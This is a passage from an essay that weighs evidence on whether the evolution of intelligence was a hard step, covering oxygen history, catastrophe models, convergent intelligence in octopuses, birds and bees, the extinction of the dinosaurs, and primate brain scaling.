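To see how much of a coincidence this is, suppose that a lack of oxygen delays evolution on every planet by between 100 million and 5.5 billion years, with each doubling of the delay equally likely. Suppose also that planets stay habitable for 5.5 billion years and that a civilisation appears soon after the delay ends. Only about 8% of civilisations would then appear after the first 4 billion years, as ours did. If there were no oxygen delay, about 80% would appear that late with five hard steps, and 27% with one. Our late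 arrival would therefore favour hard steps by a factor of between three and ten. This evidence is useful but not decisive, and it depends on an invented range of delays. If the chemistry of Earth-like planets always makes oxygen rise slowly, this evidence could disappear.

Hanson also objects that we see no sign of civilisations spreading through space. He estimates that one such civilisation arises per million galaxies. If no step was hard, something else must make them rare, and he thinks it would have to be a very large try-once step. Mills and colleagues allow for try-once conditions, such as a planet's mass, its composition and its distance from its star. But they also predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. In that case, Hanson argues, the obstacle must lie between our present stage and expansion into space.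 The strength of his objection depends on whether we should have noticed other civilisations by now. Mills and colleagues report that most scientists who search for them don't find the silence puzzling, because the searches have covered so little.

They write that they "do not claim to have successfully falsified the hard-steps model", only to have found a testable alternative. They also accept that the rise of oxygen may have been unlikely. It may have followed photosynthesis within about 100,000 years, or it may have taken hundreds of millions of years and depended on changes in Earth's crust. If most planets with photosynthesis never get enough oxygen, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological.

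Astronomers may eventually test this. If they find many planets with life but almost none with much oxygen, that would suggest that photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard. Finding many oxygen-rich planets would support Mills and colleagues' view of the early part of the history, but would leave open whether brains are common.

### Steps that a catastrophe can undo

Even spacing is also a less reliable sign of hard steps than Hanson assumes in his reply. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled what happens when a catastrophe can reverse a step.

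Suppose success requires two hard steps, and any catastrophe undoes the first step unless the second has already happened. Catastrophes strike every 50 million years on average. On a planet that succeeds, the second step had to come before the next catastrophe, so the gap between the two steps averages about 50 million years, no matter how hard the second one is. The second step would therefore look easy from the dates alone. In a habitable window of 5.5 billion years, these catastrophes would also make success about 55 times rarer.

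Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall ran a version with six steps, each with an expected wait a thousand times longer than the planet's lifetime. When the first two steps were fragile and catastrophes were very frequent, the first three steps happened at almost the same time and the rest were evenly spaced over the remaining time. In another version, more complex life was easier to destroy, and the steps came closer together towards the present. Dead ends have the same effect, as with the rival nervous systems described earlier.

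They suggest that the last 500 million years may therefore contain more hard steps than the one or two that earlier models allowed. Their candidates include the Cambrian explosion, land plants, land vertebrates, larger brains and language. If they are right, limits of this kind no longer hold, and the short wait for brains is weaker evidence that brains were easy to evolve.

But this applies to brains only if catastrophes threaten every animal that has one. They cite estimates that a gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from space, is strong enough to cause a mass extinction once every 170 million to 13.8 billion years. Bursts that would sterilise a planet are far rarer. A mass extinction usually leaves many animals with brains alive, so it wouldn't undo the step. We can't rule out worse catastrophes just because our own history lacks them, since a planet that had recently lost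 all its brains would have nobody to notice. That makes their frequency uncertain, but it doesn't show that they are common.

Some astronomers have proposed that catastrophes, rather than hard steps, delayed intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall find this unconvincing. Bursts of radiation mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, yet eukaryotic cells took over a billion years to appear. The fossils also don't show catastrophes repeatedly interrupting the growth of brains towards human size. But Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall acknowledge that their model leaves out processes that take a fixed amount of time, such as the build-up of oxygen, so these results don't count against Mills and colleagues.

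### When the window for brains opened

Premise 1 is that brains evolved soon after conditions on Earth allowed them. The oxygen record can date those conditions without relying on the animals, but that date depends on how much oxygen brains needed.

| What opened the window | Date | Wait until the oldest possible fossil brain (518 Ma) |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells, if 0.1% of present oxygen was enough | 1.9–1.6 Ga | 1.1–1.4 billion years |
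| Oxygen above 1% of the present level | 1.4–1.0 Ga | 480–880 million years |
| A rise in oxygen in the Ediacaran, if there was one | about 575 Ma | about 60 million years |
| Oxygen near its present level | 440–410 Ma | none, because brains came first |

The first brain probably evolved some tens of millions of years before the oldest fossil, which would shorten each wait slightly. The last row rules out one version of the argument, since brains clearly didn't need modern oxygen levels. Premise 1 depends on the third row, but the date in that row is when the first large animals appeared. To use it, we would need separate evidence that oxygen rose then and that brains could not have evolved with less. The sulfate record for this period is too uncertain to show that oxygen rose, and Mills and colleagues don't give a threshold for brains.

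Patel's version counts the wait from when oxygen and complex cells were both present. Taken literally, this means the first or second row, where the wait is at least 480 million years. A wait that long is almost no evidence that a step was easy. Counting from the first animal instead, on the grounds that a brain needs a body, gives a shorter wait. But this leaves out the time it took to evolve animals, so we can't use it to argue that everything after oxygen and complex cells was easy.

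## Intelligence that evolved more than once

Neither the fossils nor the oxygen record shows exactly when the wait for brains began, so the quick arrival of brains is uncertain evidence of how hard they were to evolve. Karpathy's other test, counting how many times intelligence evolved, avoids this problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence required each innovation to evolve only once, so a second origin can provide evidence about difficulty that our own origin can't.

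To see how strong this evidence could be, suppose all the lineages outside our ancestry would together need 60 billion years, on average, to evolve animal-level intelligence once. We would then expect only 0.01 other origins in the last 600 million years. If they needed only 200 million years on average, we would expect three. The table treats our own origin as given, which is a disputed choice, and assumes that the other origins are independent.

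| Other origins found | Chance if the average wait is 60 billion years | Chance if the average wait is 200 million years | How much this favours the shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1% | 95% | about 95 times |
| At least two | 0.005% | 80% | about 16,000 times |

By comparison, even a wait of only 20 million years for the first brains would favour an easy step by a factor of about 50. The count of independent origins is also a minimum, since other clever lineages may have died out without leaving a trace. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the origins were in fact independent.

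### Octopuses

The wormlike common ancestor of humans and octopuses was also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes, and most of its descendants never became clever. An octopus, however, has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. Its central brain forms a ring around the gullet, and the arms can reach and grasp with little direction from the brain. According to Shulman and Bostrom, octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles.

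Many stories about octopus intelligence come from aquariums, where octopuses have unscrewed jars and escaped from tanks, but controlled tests are better evidence. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push? Octopuses Solve a Puzzle Problem*, trained seven octopuses to take food from an L-shaped container. They then put the container behind a partition with a tight hole, so the octopuses had to turn the container and combine pulling with pushing to get it through. Later rounds changed the starting position or made the partition opaque. The octopuses slowed down at each change, but all seven mastered every version.

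This is good evidence of flexible learning, although seven animals is a small sample and the test doesn't show how an octopus would compare with a squirrel. In the wild, veined octopuses carry halves of coconut shells across the seafloor and later assemble them into a shelter. Many biologists count this as tool use because the shells are awkward to carry and don't benefit the octopus until it needs shelter.

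The evidence that octopuses learn from one another is weaker. Fiorito and Scotto (1992), in *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris*, let octopuses watch a trained animal attack either a red or a white ball. The observers then usually attacked the same colour. Critics questioned whether the observers were copying, partly because octopuses are mostly solitary and have little opportunity to learn from others.

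### Crows and parrots

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived 300–320 million years ago and would have looked something like a lizard. Shulman and Bostrom describe Betty, a captive crow who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) later found, in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, that wild-caught birds of her species also bend twigs when making tools, so Betty may have adapted a natural habit rather than invented the solution. The case for bird intelligence doesn't depend on Betty. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* cites experiments on abstract number skills, causal reasoning and anticipation of the future. An African grey parrot called Alex also learned to count and identify objects.

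The lizard-like common ancestor of crows and apes was probably not as clever as a crow, so the two must have acquired most of their abilities separately. It is less clear how much of the underlying neural machinery they inherited. Much of it lies in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of the pallium is neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds lack this sheet, and their pallium consists largely of clusters of neurons, including a large region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR).

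Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts a long dispute about these structures. In the 1960s, the anatomist Harvey Karten traced the wiring of the DVR and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from their common ancestor. A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the DVR and neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

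Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 tested these views with methods that can identify individual cell types. All three distinguished excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, from inhibitory neurons, which make other cells less active.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how sensory circuits form. In mammals, birds and reptiles, one group of excitatory neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The team injected chick and gecko embryos with a chemical that marks cells born at a particular time. They then tracked where those cells ended up and compared the order in which the neurons were born with the order in mice.

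The circuits form in different orders in chicks and mice. In the chick's DVR, neurons that receive sensory signals are among the first to appear, whereas in the mouse neocortex other neurons come before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine signals, but in the visual part of the chick's DVR, the last ones stay outside the circuit. Chicks have a second circuit, in the hyperpallium, which grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. A neuron's birth time didn't predict its role there. Geckos seem to have one circuit that forms in the mammalian order and another that forms like the chick's DVR, but this finding is based on only two or three embryos for each stage.

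Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early. When a program sorted the combined cells into groups, four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from a single species, while none of the four inhibitory groups did. The team concluded that birds and mammals had inherited similar inhibitory neurons but evolved their sensory circuits separately.

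This conclusion assumes, as they openly state, that inherited circuits should still develop from the same place and in a similar way. They had some support for this, because the same dating method showed that the cerebellum, another part of the brain, forms in much the same order across these groups. But some biologists count cells as inherited if their gene activity matches, even if the cells develop differently.

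Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues catalogued cells from the chicken pallium and compared them with cells from mice and reptiles in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025). In the 2024 preprint, they report data from 91,829 cells in adult chickens and new samples from mice and a lizard. They used three methods to match cells, in case one gave misleading results. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons had clear counterparts in mice, as did excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had mostly diverged, although those in one bird region, the mesopallium, resembled neurons deep in the mammalian neocortex.

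They also found that neurons in the hyperpallium and part of the DVR become more alike late in development, despite starting in different parts of the embryo. Similar gene activity therefore doesn't prove a shared origin, which supports Rueda-Alaña and colleagues. But where a neuron starts also doesn't always determine what it becomes, so a difference in starting place is weaker evidence than Puelles's argument suggests.

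The third team, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), studied the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each kind of cell. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, they trained deep learning models to recognise these switches in humans, mice and chickens. The switches in inhibitory neurons were very similar in all three species, but those in excitatory neurons varied. The mesopallium again matched the deep neocortex. According to a summary reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Reveals How Brain Cells Evolved Over 320 Million Years*, chicken switches placed in mouse brains were active in the expected mouse cells. The team inferred that some of this control system probably dates back to the common ancestor.

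So birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, using some inherited cells and genetic controls. The circuits aren't identical. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that in birds, the neurons that combine signals send more feedback to the other two kinds, and sensory neurons in the DVR connect directly to a region involved in movement. Experts still disagree about whose view the results support. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, sided with Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the results were closer to Karten's view.

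None of the three teams studied intelligence directly. Chickens are less clever than crows, and geckos have similar circuits but aren't known for problem-solving. These circuits may be necessary for a clever vertebrate, but something else must explain why crows and parrots are so much cleverer than most birds. The number of neurons is probably one factor, since crows and parrots have small brains with very densely packed neurons.

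### Complex bodies in three phyla

In *The Cambrian Explosion and the Origins of Embodied Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Michael Trestman linked the evolution of such abilities to complex active bodies. He defined these as bodies with appendages that can make many controlled movements, senses that work at a distance, such as sight, and the ability to move around and handle objects. An animal with such a body has many movements to control and many actions to choose between, so it would benefit from a good brain. He counted such bodies in only three of roughly 35 animal phyla: arthropods, chordates and molluscs.

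The count seems reasonable, but it depends on where we draw the line. Some swimming bristle worms have large eyes with lenses, and velvet worms walk on many legs and hunt, so both come close to qualifying. Most molluscs and some chordates don't qualify. Clams and sea squirts, for example, spend their adult lives largely or entirely in one place. Simple brains are far more widespread than complex active bodies and occur in most bilaterian phyla.

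We shouldn't treat three out of 35 as a success rate, because phyla are not equal trials. They differ enormously in size, and biologists defined them by body plan rather than by how much opportunity they had to become clever. To judge how hard such bodies are for a whole planet to evolve, we should count how many times they arose in total. Two cases remain if we leave out our own phylum.

Arthropods are perhaps the most surprising of the three, because their brains are so small. A honeybee has just under a million neurons. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Other bees learned by watching a trained bee move the most distant of three balls. On their own turn, they usually chose a nearer ball, even when it was a different colour, so they hadn't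 just copied the movement. Flexible learning may therefore not require a large brain, though this doesn't show that a bumblebee has the general abilities of a squirrel.

### Comb jellies and the origin of neurons

Octopuses, bees and crows all inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems had evolved only once, in which case they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals with a network of neurons but no brain, may have evolved neurons separately.

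The animal family tree is one reason to think neurons may have evolved more than once. Sponges have no neurons, and neither do placozoans, which are tiny flat animals. If comb jellies were the first group to branch off from all other animals, the two main possibilities are that neurons evolved once, before that split, and were later lost in both sponges and placozoans, or that they evolved twice, in comb jellies and in the common ancestor of jellyfish and bilaterians.

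*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that comb jellies branched off first. The researchers compared which genes sit together on the same chromosomes in animals and their single-celled relatives. Certain groups of genes are still separate in comb jellies and the single-celled relatives, but have merged and become thoroughly mixed in sponges and most other animals. Mixed genes are very unlikely to separate again, so the mixing probably happened after comb jellies had branched off.

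Comb jelly neurons are also unusual. In *The ctenophore genome and the evolutionary origins of neural systems* (2014), Moroz, Kocot and colleagues reported that comb jellies seem to lack the usual pathways for several common chemical messengers, including serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems* (2023), Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues examined a young comb jelly with an electron microscope and found that neurons in its nerve net were fused by a continuous membrane. Neurons in most other animals are separate cells that communicate mainly across small gaps.

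However, biologists still dispute which animal group branched off first. In *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, Steenwyk and King (2025) analysed large sets of genes and concluded that it was sponges. If they are right, it is easier to explain all neurons by a single origin after sponges split off. Even if comb jellies branched first, counting gains and losses doesn't settle how many times neurons evolved, because a complex trait is usually easier to lose than to evolve. Some unusual features of comb jelly neurons could also have evolved later, over more than half a billion years.

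Comb jelly neurons also share much with ours, including electrical signalling and many of the proteins used to release chemical messages. Sponges and some single-celled organisms have versions of these proteins too, so neurons could have evolved separately in two lineages from the same parts. A second origin is plausible but unproven. If neurons did evolve twice, they are unlikely to be an extremely hard step for animals that already have those parts. This would be weaker evidence about brains, because comb jellies have had neurons for hundreds of millions of years without evolving brains.

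### What the lineages inherited

The factors of 95 and 16,000 rest on the assumption that each origin was independent. But every clever animal inherited some innovations from ancestors it shares with us, and the more recently its lineage split from ours, the more of them it inherited.

| Clever animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | What that ancestor had already evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and bees | At least 560 Ma | Neurons, a simple nervous system, light-sensitive proteins |
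| Crows and parrots | 300–320 Ma | All of the above, a vertebrate brain, many kinds of inhibitory neuron |
| Elephants | About 100 Ma | All of the above, a neocortex |

Elephants are the weakest of these cases because they and apes both started with a mammal's brain. Elephants use tools and seem to recognise themselves in mirrors, and one review cited by Shulman and Bostrom judged them comparable to the non-human great apes. But their intelligence shows only that a mammal's brain can be improved in more than one lineage.

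Octopuses are the strongest case of intelligence evolving separately from ours, although even they share some inheritance with us. Shulman and Bostrom compare their intelligence to eyes, which evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy. All of those eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and many depend on a control gene called *PAX6*. Our common ancestor with octopuses already had both. It may also have had some obscure feature that later made clever brains possible, and that feature could have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

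The common ancestor's nervous system may have been more elaborate than its wormlike body suggests. *Profiling by image registration reveals common origin of annelid mushroom bodies and vertebrate pallium* (Tomer, Denes and colleagues, 2010) compared gene activity in a ragworm's learning centres with that in the vertebrate pallium. It found such similar patterns that it concluded both had evolved from a structure in the common ancestor. However, *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords* (Martín-Durán, Pang and colleagues, 2018) found that the genes thought to mark an inherited nerve cord often had different patterns in other worms, and argued that nerve cords had evolved several times. This makes shared gene activity weaker evidence of an ancestral structure, although the study examined nerve cords rather than learning centres.

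The evidence from repeated origins could be much less useful if the clever lineages shared a lucky ancestor. Suppose that only one planet in a thousand gets an early nervous system that can evolve into a clever brain, and that clever animals then evolve easily in many lineages. On planets with observers, the chance of at least two other origins would be 80%, the same as if intelligence evolved easily on every planet with animals. Octopuses and crows therefore don't help us choose between these two hypotheses, and are evidence only against the idea that each clever lineage needed its own stroke of luck.

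This still narrows down where a hard step could be. Shulman concludes that a hard step towards this level of intelligence is unlikely to have come much after the Cambrian, because octopuses and vertebrates would both have needed to pass it. Any such step probably came in or before their common ancestor. That's a problem for Patel's suggestion that evolution could quickly find the algorithm once there was oxygen and complex cells. Around a billion years passed between complex cells and the wormlike ancestor, and repeated origins provide very little evidence about that period.

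All these lineages also evolved on the same planet. Earth's geology or its position in the Solar System might be unusually favourable to intelligence, which would have helped octopuses as well as humans. Shulman and Bostrom think this matters less for engineers, who don't need to recreate a planet, but it does matter for anyone estimating how common intelligence is elsewhere.

### Whether the dinosaurs held brains back

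A shared catastrophe could have had a similar effect. One argument relies on old charts of relative brain size, which appear to show no increase during the Mesozoic era (252 to 66 Ma) and a rapid rise after an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs. Perhaps dinosaurs kept brains small, and intelligence could evolve only after an impact big enough to remove them without killing everything else. If so, intelligence in humans, crows and elephants would all depend on the same lucky event.

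These charts use the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with what we would expect for its body size. A common formula for mammals, with both masses in grams, is

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

A 1-kilogram mammal should have a brain of about 12 grams, so one with a 24-gram brain has an encephalization quotient (EQ) of 2. Humans have an EQ of about 7.

More recent fossil evidence contradicts the claim that nothing changed in the Mesozoic. Rowe, Macrini and Luo (2011), in *Fossil evidence on origin of the mammalian brain*, scanned the skulls of two close relatives of mammals from the Early Jurassic. Relative to body size, the brain of *Morganucodon* was about 50% larger than those of earlier members of its lineage, and *Hadrocodium* showed another increase of similar size. The researchers linked much of this growth to smell and touch. It happened while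 dinosaurs were alive, although both animals still had smaller brains for their body size than most modern mammals.

In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues used scans of fossil skulls to show that mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains after the impact. Relative brain size fell for about 10 million years and rose substantially only in the Eocene. The extinction may have made large brains possible, but something else probably made them worthwhile, perhaps competition in more crowded ecosystems.

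The evidence from birds fits the argument better. Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, analysed more than 2,000 living birds along with fossil birds and dinosaurs. They found no significant increase in relative brain size when birds evolved from dinosaurs, but inferred several rapid shifts soon after the end-Cretaceous extinction. Crows and parrots later evolved the largest brains relative to body size. Parrots did so mainly by evolving smaller bodies, while in crows both body and brain grew, with the brain growing faster. This suggests that the two groups became clever at least partly independently, even though they are fairly close relatives.

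EQ is also a crude measure of ability. As the parrots show, a lineage can raise its EQ just by evolving a smaller body. EQ also doesn't account for how densely neurons are packed, which is one of the main reasons birds perform so well with small brains. An animal's behaviour therefore can't be inferred from its EQ, and dinosaurs may have been more or less clever than theirs suggests.

The extinction plausibly helped both large-brained birds and large-brained mammals, so we shouldn't treat them as fully independent cases. Octopuses are harder to fit into this account. The extinction killed their relatives the ammonites and several groups of marine reptiles, so it could have changed which animals octopuses competed with or fled from. But soft brains rarely fossilise, and nobody knows whether octopuses became clever before or after the extinction.

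### Gould and Conway Morris

Two palaeontologists, Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris, long disagreed about how much such accidents matter. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould asked what would happen if the history of life were rewound and run again. He expected a very different result each time, almost certainly without humans. He relied heavily on the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of Cambrian animals about 508 million years old. Gould argued that no expert alive in the Cambrian could have predicted which of its many strange creatures would leave descendants. If *Pikaia*, a small swimming chordate, and its relatives had died out, there might be no vertebrates.

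Later researchers weakened this argument by showing that many of the strangest animals were early relatives of arthropods and other living groups, rather than animals with entirely separate body plans. Mass extinctions are stronger evidence for Gould. Species can't adapt to an asteroid impact in advance, so the traits that help them survive one may be unrelated to those that made them successful before. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years without replacing them, and Gould thought they would probably have remained small without the impact.

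Conway Morris had also studied the Burgess Shale animals but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected hundreds of cases of convergent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. Bats and dolphins both find prey by echolocation. A South American relative of marsupials evolved long canines like those of a sabre-toothed cat. He argued that only a limited number of designs work well and that evolution produces them repeatedly, so something like human intelligence was very likely to appear on Earth eventually. He also thought that the origin of life might be so improbable that there is no other life in the universe.

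His evidence is strongest for abilities such as sight and problem-solving, which appear in distant lineages with different anatomy. But a list of examples of convergence doesn't show how often evolution failed to converge. A trunk, for example, would seem useful to many animals, but no living group other than elephants has evolved anything quite like one. Much of the convergence on his list also occurred in lineages that inherited the same genes and tissues.

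Bacteria allow a direct test of Gould's thought experiment, because researchers can freeze them and restart evolution from an earlier point. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) studied 12 populations descended from one ancestor and grown for tens of thousands of generations in a solution containing citrate, which the bacteria normally can't use when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to use it, after about 31,500 generations. When the team restarted that population from frozen samples, it evolved the ability again much more often from later samples than from earlier ones. An earlier mutation had apparently made this more likely, without any obvious sign at the time.

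That result supports Gould, but the wait also depended on the conditions. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew similar bacteria with citrate as their main food. The same ability evolved repeatedly, in some cases within 100 generations. An innovation that looks like a rare accident in one environment can therefore be almost routine in another.

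Conway Morris has the better case on animal-level intelligence. Octopuses and crows evolved it from very different starting points, and accidents such as the extinction of the dinosaurs may have affected when and in which groups it appeared more than whether it appeared. His conclusion about human-level intelligence needs much more evidence, because there is no second example of it.

### Clever brains that may not scale

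Even if animal-level intelligence evolves easily, it may not usually lead any further. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with chess programs, which can beat any human at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. An octopus or a crow is far more general than a chess program, but its brain could still depend on methods that work well up to a point and then can't be extended.

Octopus brains may be hard to scale up for physical reasons. Octopus nerve fibres lack myelin, the fatty insulation that lets vertebrate neurons send signals quickly along thin fibres, so a much larger octopus brain might be slow or take up a lot of space. The gullet also passes through the brain. Birds face a different limit, since a heavier brain makes flying harder. But these are limits of particular bodies, and a flightless bird could in principle have a heavier brain. They don't show that a crow's way of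 learning or solving problems would fail in a larger brain.

This objection matters for premise 3, that animal-level intelligence is most of the way to human-level intelligence. It doesn't affect the evidence that a squirrel's level of ability is easy to evolve. Shulman lists three explanations for why Earth has several clever species and one that builds civilisations. Every step to human-level intelligence may be easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or the clever species' common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. In the third case, most planets with animals might have nothing cleverer than a worm, and animals like octopuses and crows would be common only on planets where observers could evolve.

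## The step from animal to human intelligence

Premise 3 is that animal-level intelligence is most of the way to human-level intelligence. Even if this is true of the brain, the remaining step could still be hard to evolve, because a small change to a brain can be very unlikely.

### Sutton's squirrel

Patel took the squirrel example from his earlier interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton said, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there", meaning to an understanding of human intelligence, and called language "a small veneer on the surface". His claim was narrower than the version Patel later gave Karpathy, because it was only about how much scientists would still have to explain. Patel turned it into a claim about how much engineers would still have to build, and then used it to interpret the fossil record.

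Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A squirrel meets this definition because it predicts what will happen, tries things and adjusts to the results. Sutton regards prediction and trial and error as the basic learning processes of all animals, and he denies that imitation is one. Squirrels learn without going to school, so in his view schooling and culture are late additions to much older ways of learning.

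Patel objected that the aim should be to explain what distinguishes humans, since no other animal has gone to the Moon or made semiconductors. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and nobody could work all of this out alone. Each generation copies its elders and makes small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but still considered culture a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

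They could both be right. A seal hunter may learn in much the same way as a squirrel and still depend on something squirrels lack. To assess premise 3, we need to know how large a change evolution had to make and how likely that change was.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The best evidence that little had to change comes from counting neurons, which the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel does by dissolving brains and counting the cell nuclei. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) disputes several standard claims, including that humans have 100 billion neurons and an overdeveloped cortex. She estimates that humans have about 86 billion neurons, roughly what we would expect if a typical primate brain grew to human size.

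Primate brains add neurons with unusually little extra weight. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than the size of the brain. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs about 1.5 kilograms, but it would weigh tens of kilograms if it followed the rodent pattern.

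This complicates Patel's squirrel example, because squirrels are rodents. A squirrel may learn much as we do, but a rodent brain is a poor starting point for evolving one with many more neurons.

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain follows the other primate rules too. Its grey and white matter have the expected volumes, and the ratio of neurons in the cortex to those in the rest of the brain is normal for a primate. The human brain stands out for its total number of cortical neurons, which Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* puts at 16 billion, compared with 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

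Neuron counts may also explain why elephants aren't cleverer than people. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of the elephant's specialised senses and movements. That leaves only about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

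Pilot whales fit less well, as Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* points out. A team led by Heidi Mortensen estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human. The team extrapolated from thin slices instead of dissolving the tissue, so its figure may not be comparable with the human one. If the estimate is right, intelligence can't depend only on the number of cortical neurons.

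Growing a primate brain to human size may have needed few genetic changes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes most of the increase in size to changes in a few regulators, which kept the brain growing at its rapid foetal rate into early infancy. It adds that the brain of the aye-aye, a lemur, differs more from the brains of the first mammals than ours does.

Some researchers think this account leaves out too much. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway maintains in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, a 2005 feature article, that reorganisation mattered at least as much as size. The article's example is a large spindle-shaped neuron that scientists then believed only apes and humans had. Researchers have since found similar cells in whales and elephants, which weakens the example but not Holloway's general point. Herculano-Houzel's method dissolves the brain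 and destroys its connections, so it can't detect a change in wiring. The neuron counts are therefore consistent with language having needed new circuits.

### Why bigger brains rarely pay

If a primate brain mainly had to grow to reach human intelligence, we still need to explain why so few lineages grew large brains. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman says that for most animals a bigger brain does more harm than good. It uses energy that could have gone into fighting disease or surviving a famine, and it is of little use without a long childhood in which to learn.

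Long childhoods are extremely risky for small animals because their death rates are high. Only animals with low death rates can spend years learning. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of dying every three months. Its chance of surviving a 30-month childhood is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. An animal with a 5% chance of dying each year has a 46% chance of surviving a 15-year childhood.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gives another reason in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. Branwen thinks general intelligence is a slow, resource-intensive and unreliable way to solve most problems. If a problem stays the same for long enough, animals can evolve to be born with the solution. Learning is worthwhile only when a problem is important but changes too quickly for a solution to evolve.

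In the Karpathy interview, Patel attributed to both men the view that birds and primates each evolved a kind of brain that could become more intelligent by growing, but only the ancestors of humans also had a way of life in which each small increase was useful. On this view, their hands let them benefit from learning to use tools, and cooking partly broke down their food before they ate it, which left more energy for the brain. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* suggests that the need to stay light enough to fly made birds' neurons small and tightly packed, whereas primates could add neurons by enlarging the whole brain.

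Flight can't be the only thing that limited birds' brain size. The kakapo, a New Zealand parrot, lost the ability to fly and became the heaviest living parrot, but it did not evolve an exceptionally large brain. This fits the wider theory, since removing one constraint isn't enough if an animal with that way of life wouldn't benefit from a bigger brain.

Energy may have been the main limit on brain size in apes. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an ape living on raw food would not have enough time each day to eat what a very large body and a human-sized brain together require. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking removed this limit. National Geographic noted that a shift towards meat and fat might have had the same effect, and that the calculation can't show which change was responsible.

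The theory explains why other clever animals stopped short of human intelligence without supposing that their brains lacked some crucial mechanism. But it doesn't make human-level intelligence likely, because the right way of life may be as rare as any mutation. If it required five independent conditions, each met by one lineage in ten, only one lineage in 100,000 would meet them all. The real odds may be much better, because the conditions probably tend to occur together. Living in trees, for example, favours both good hands and good eyesight. Nobody has a way to measure these odds. The theory may also seem more convincing than it should. If elephants had developed human-level intelligence, people would probably credit the trunk, because it's easy to find reasons for an outcome we already know.

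Chimpanzees are harder for the theory to explain than crows. They have hands, long childhoods, complex societies and a primate brain, but they don't have anything like a human way of life.

### Culture as a separate innovation

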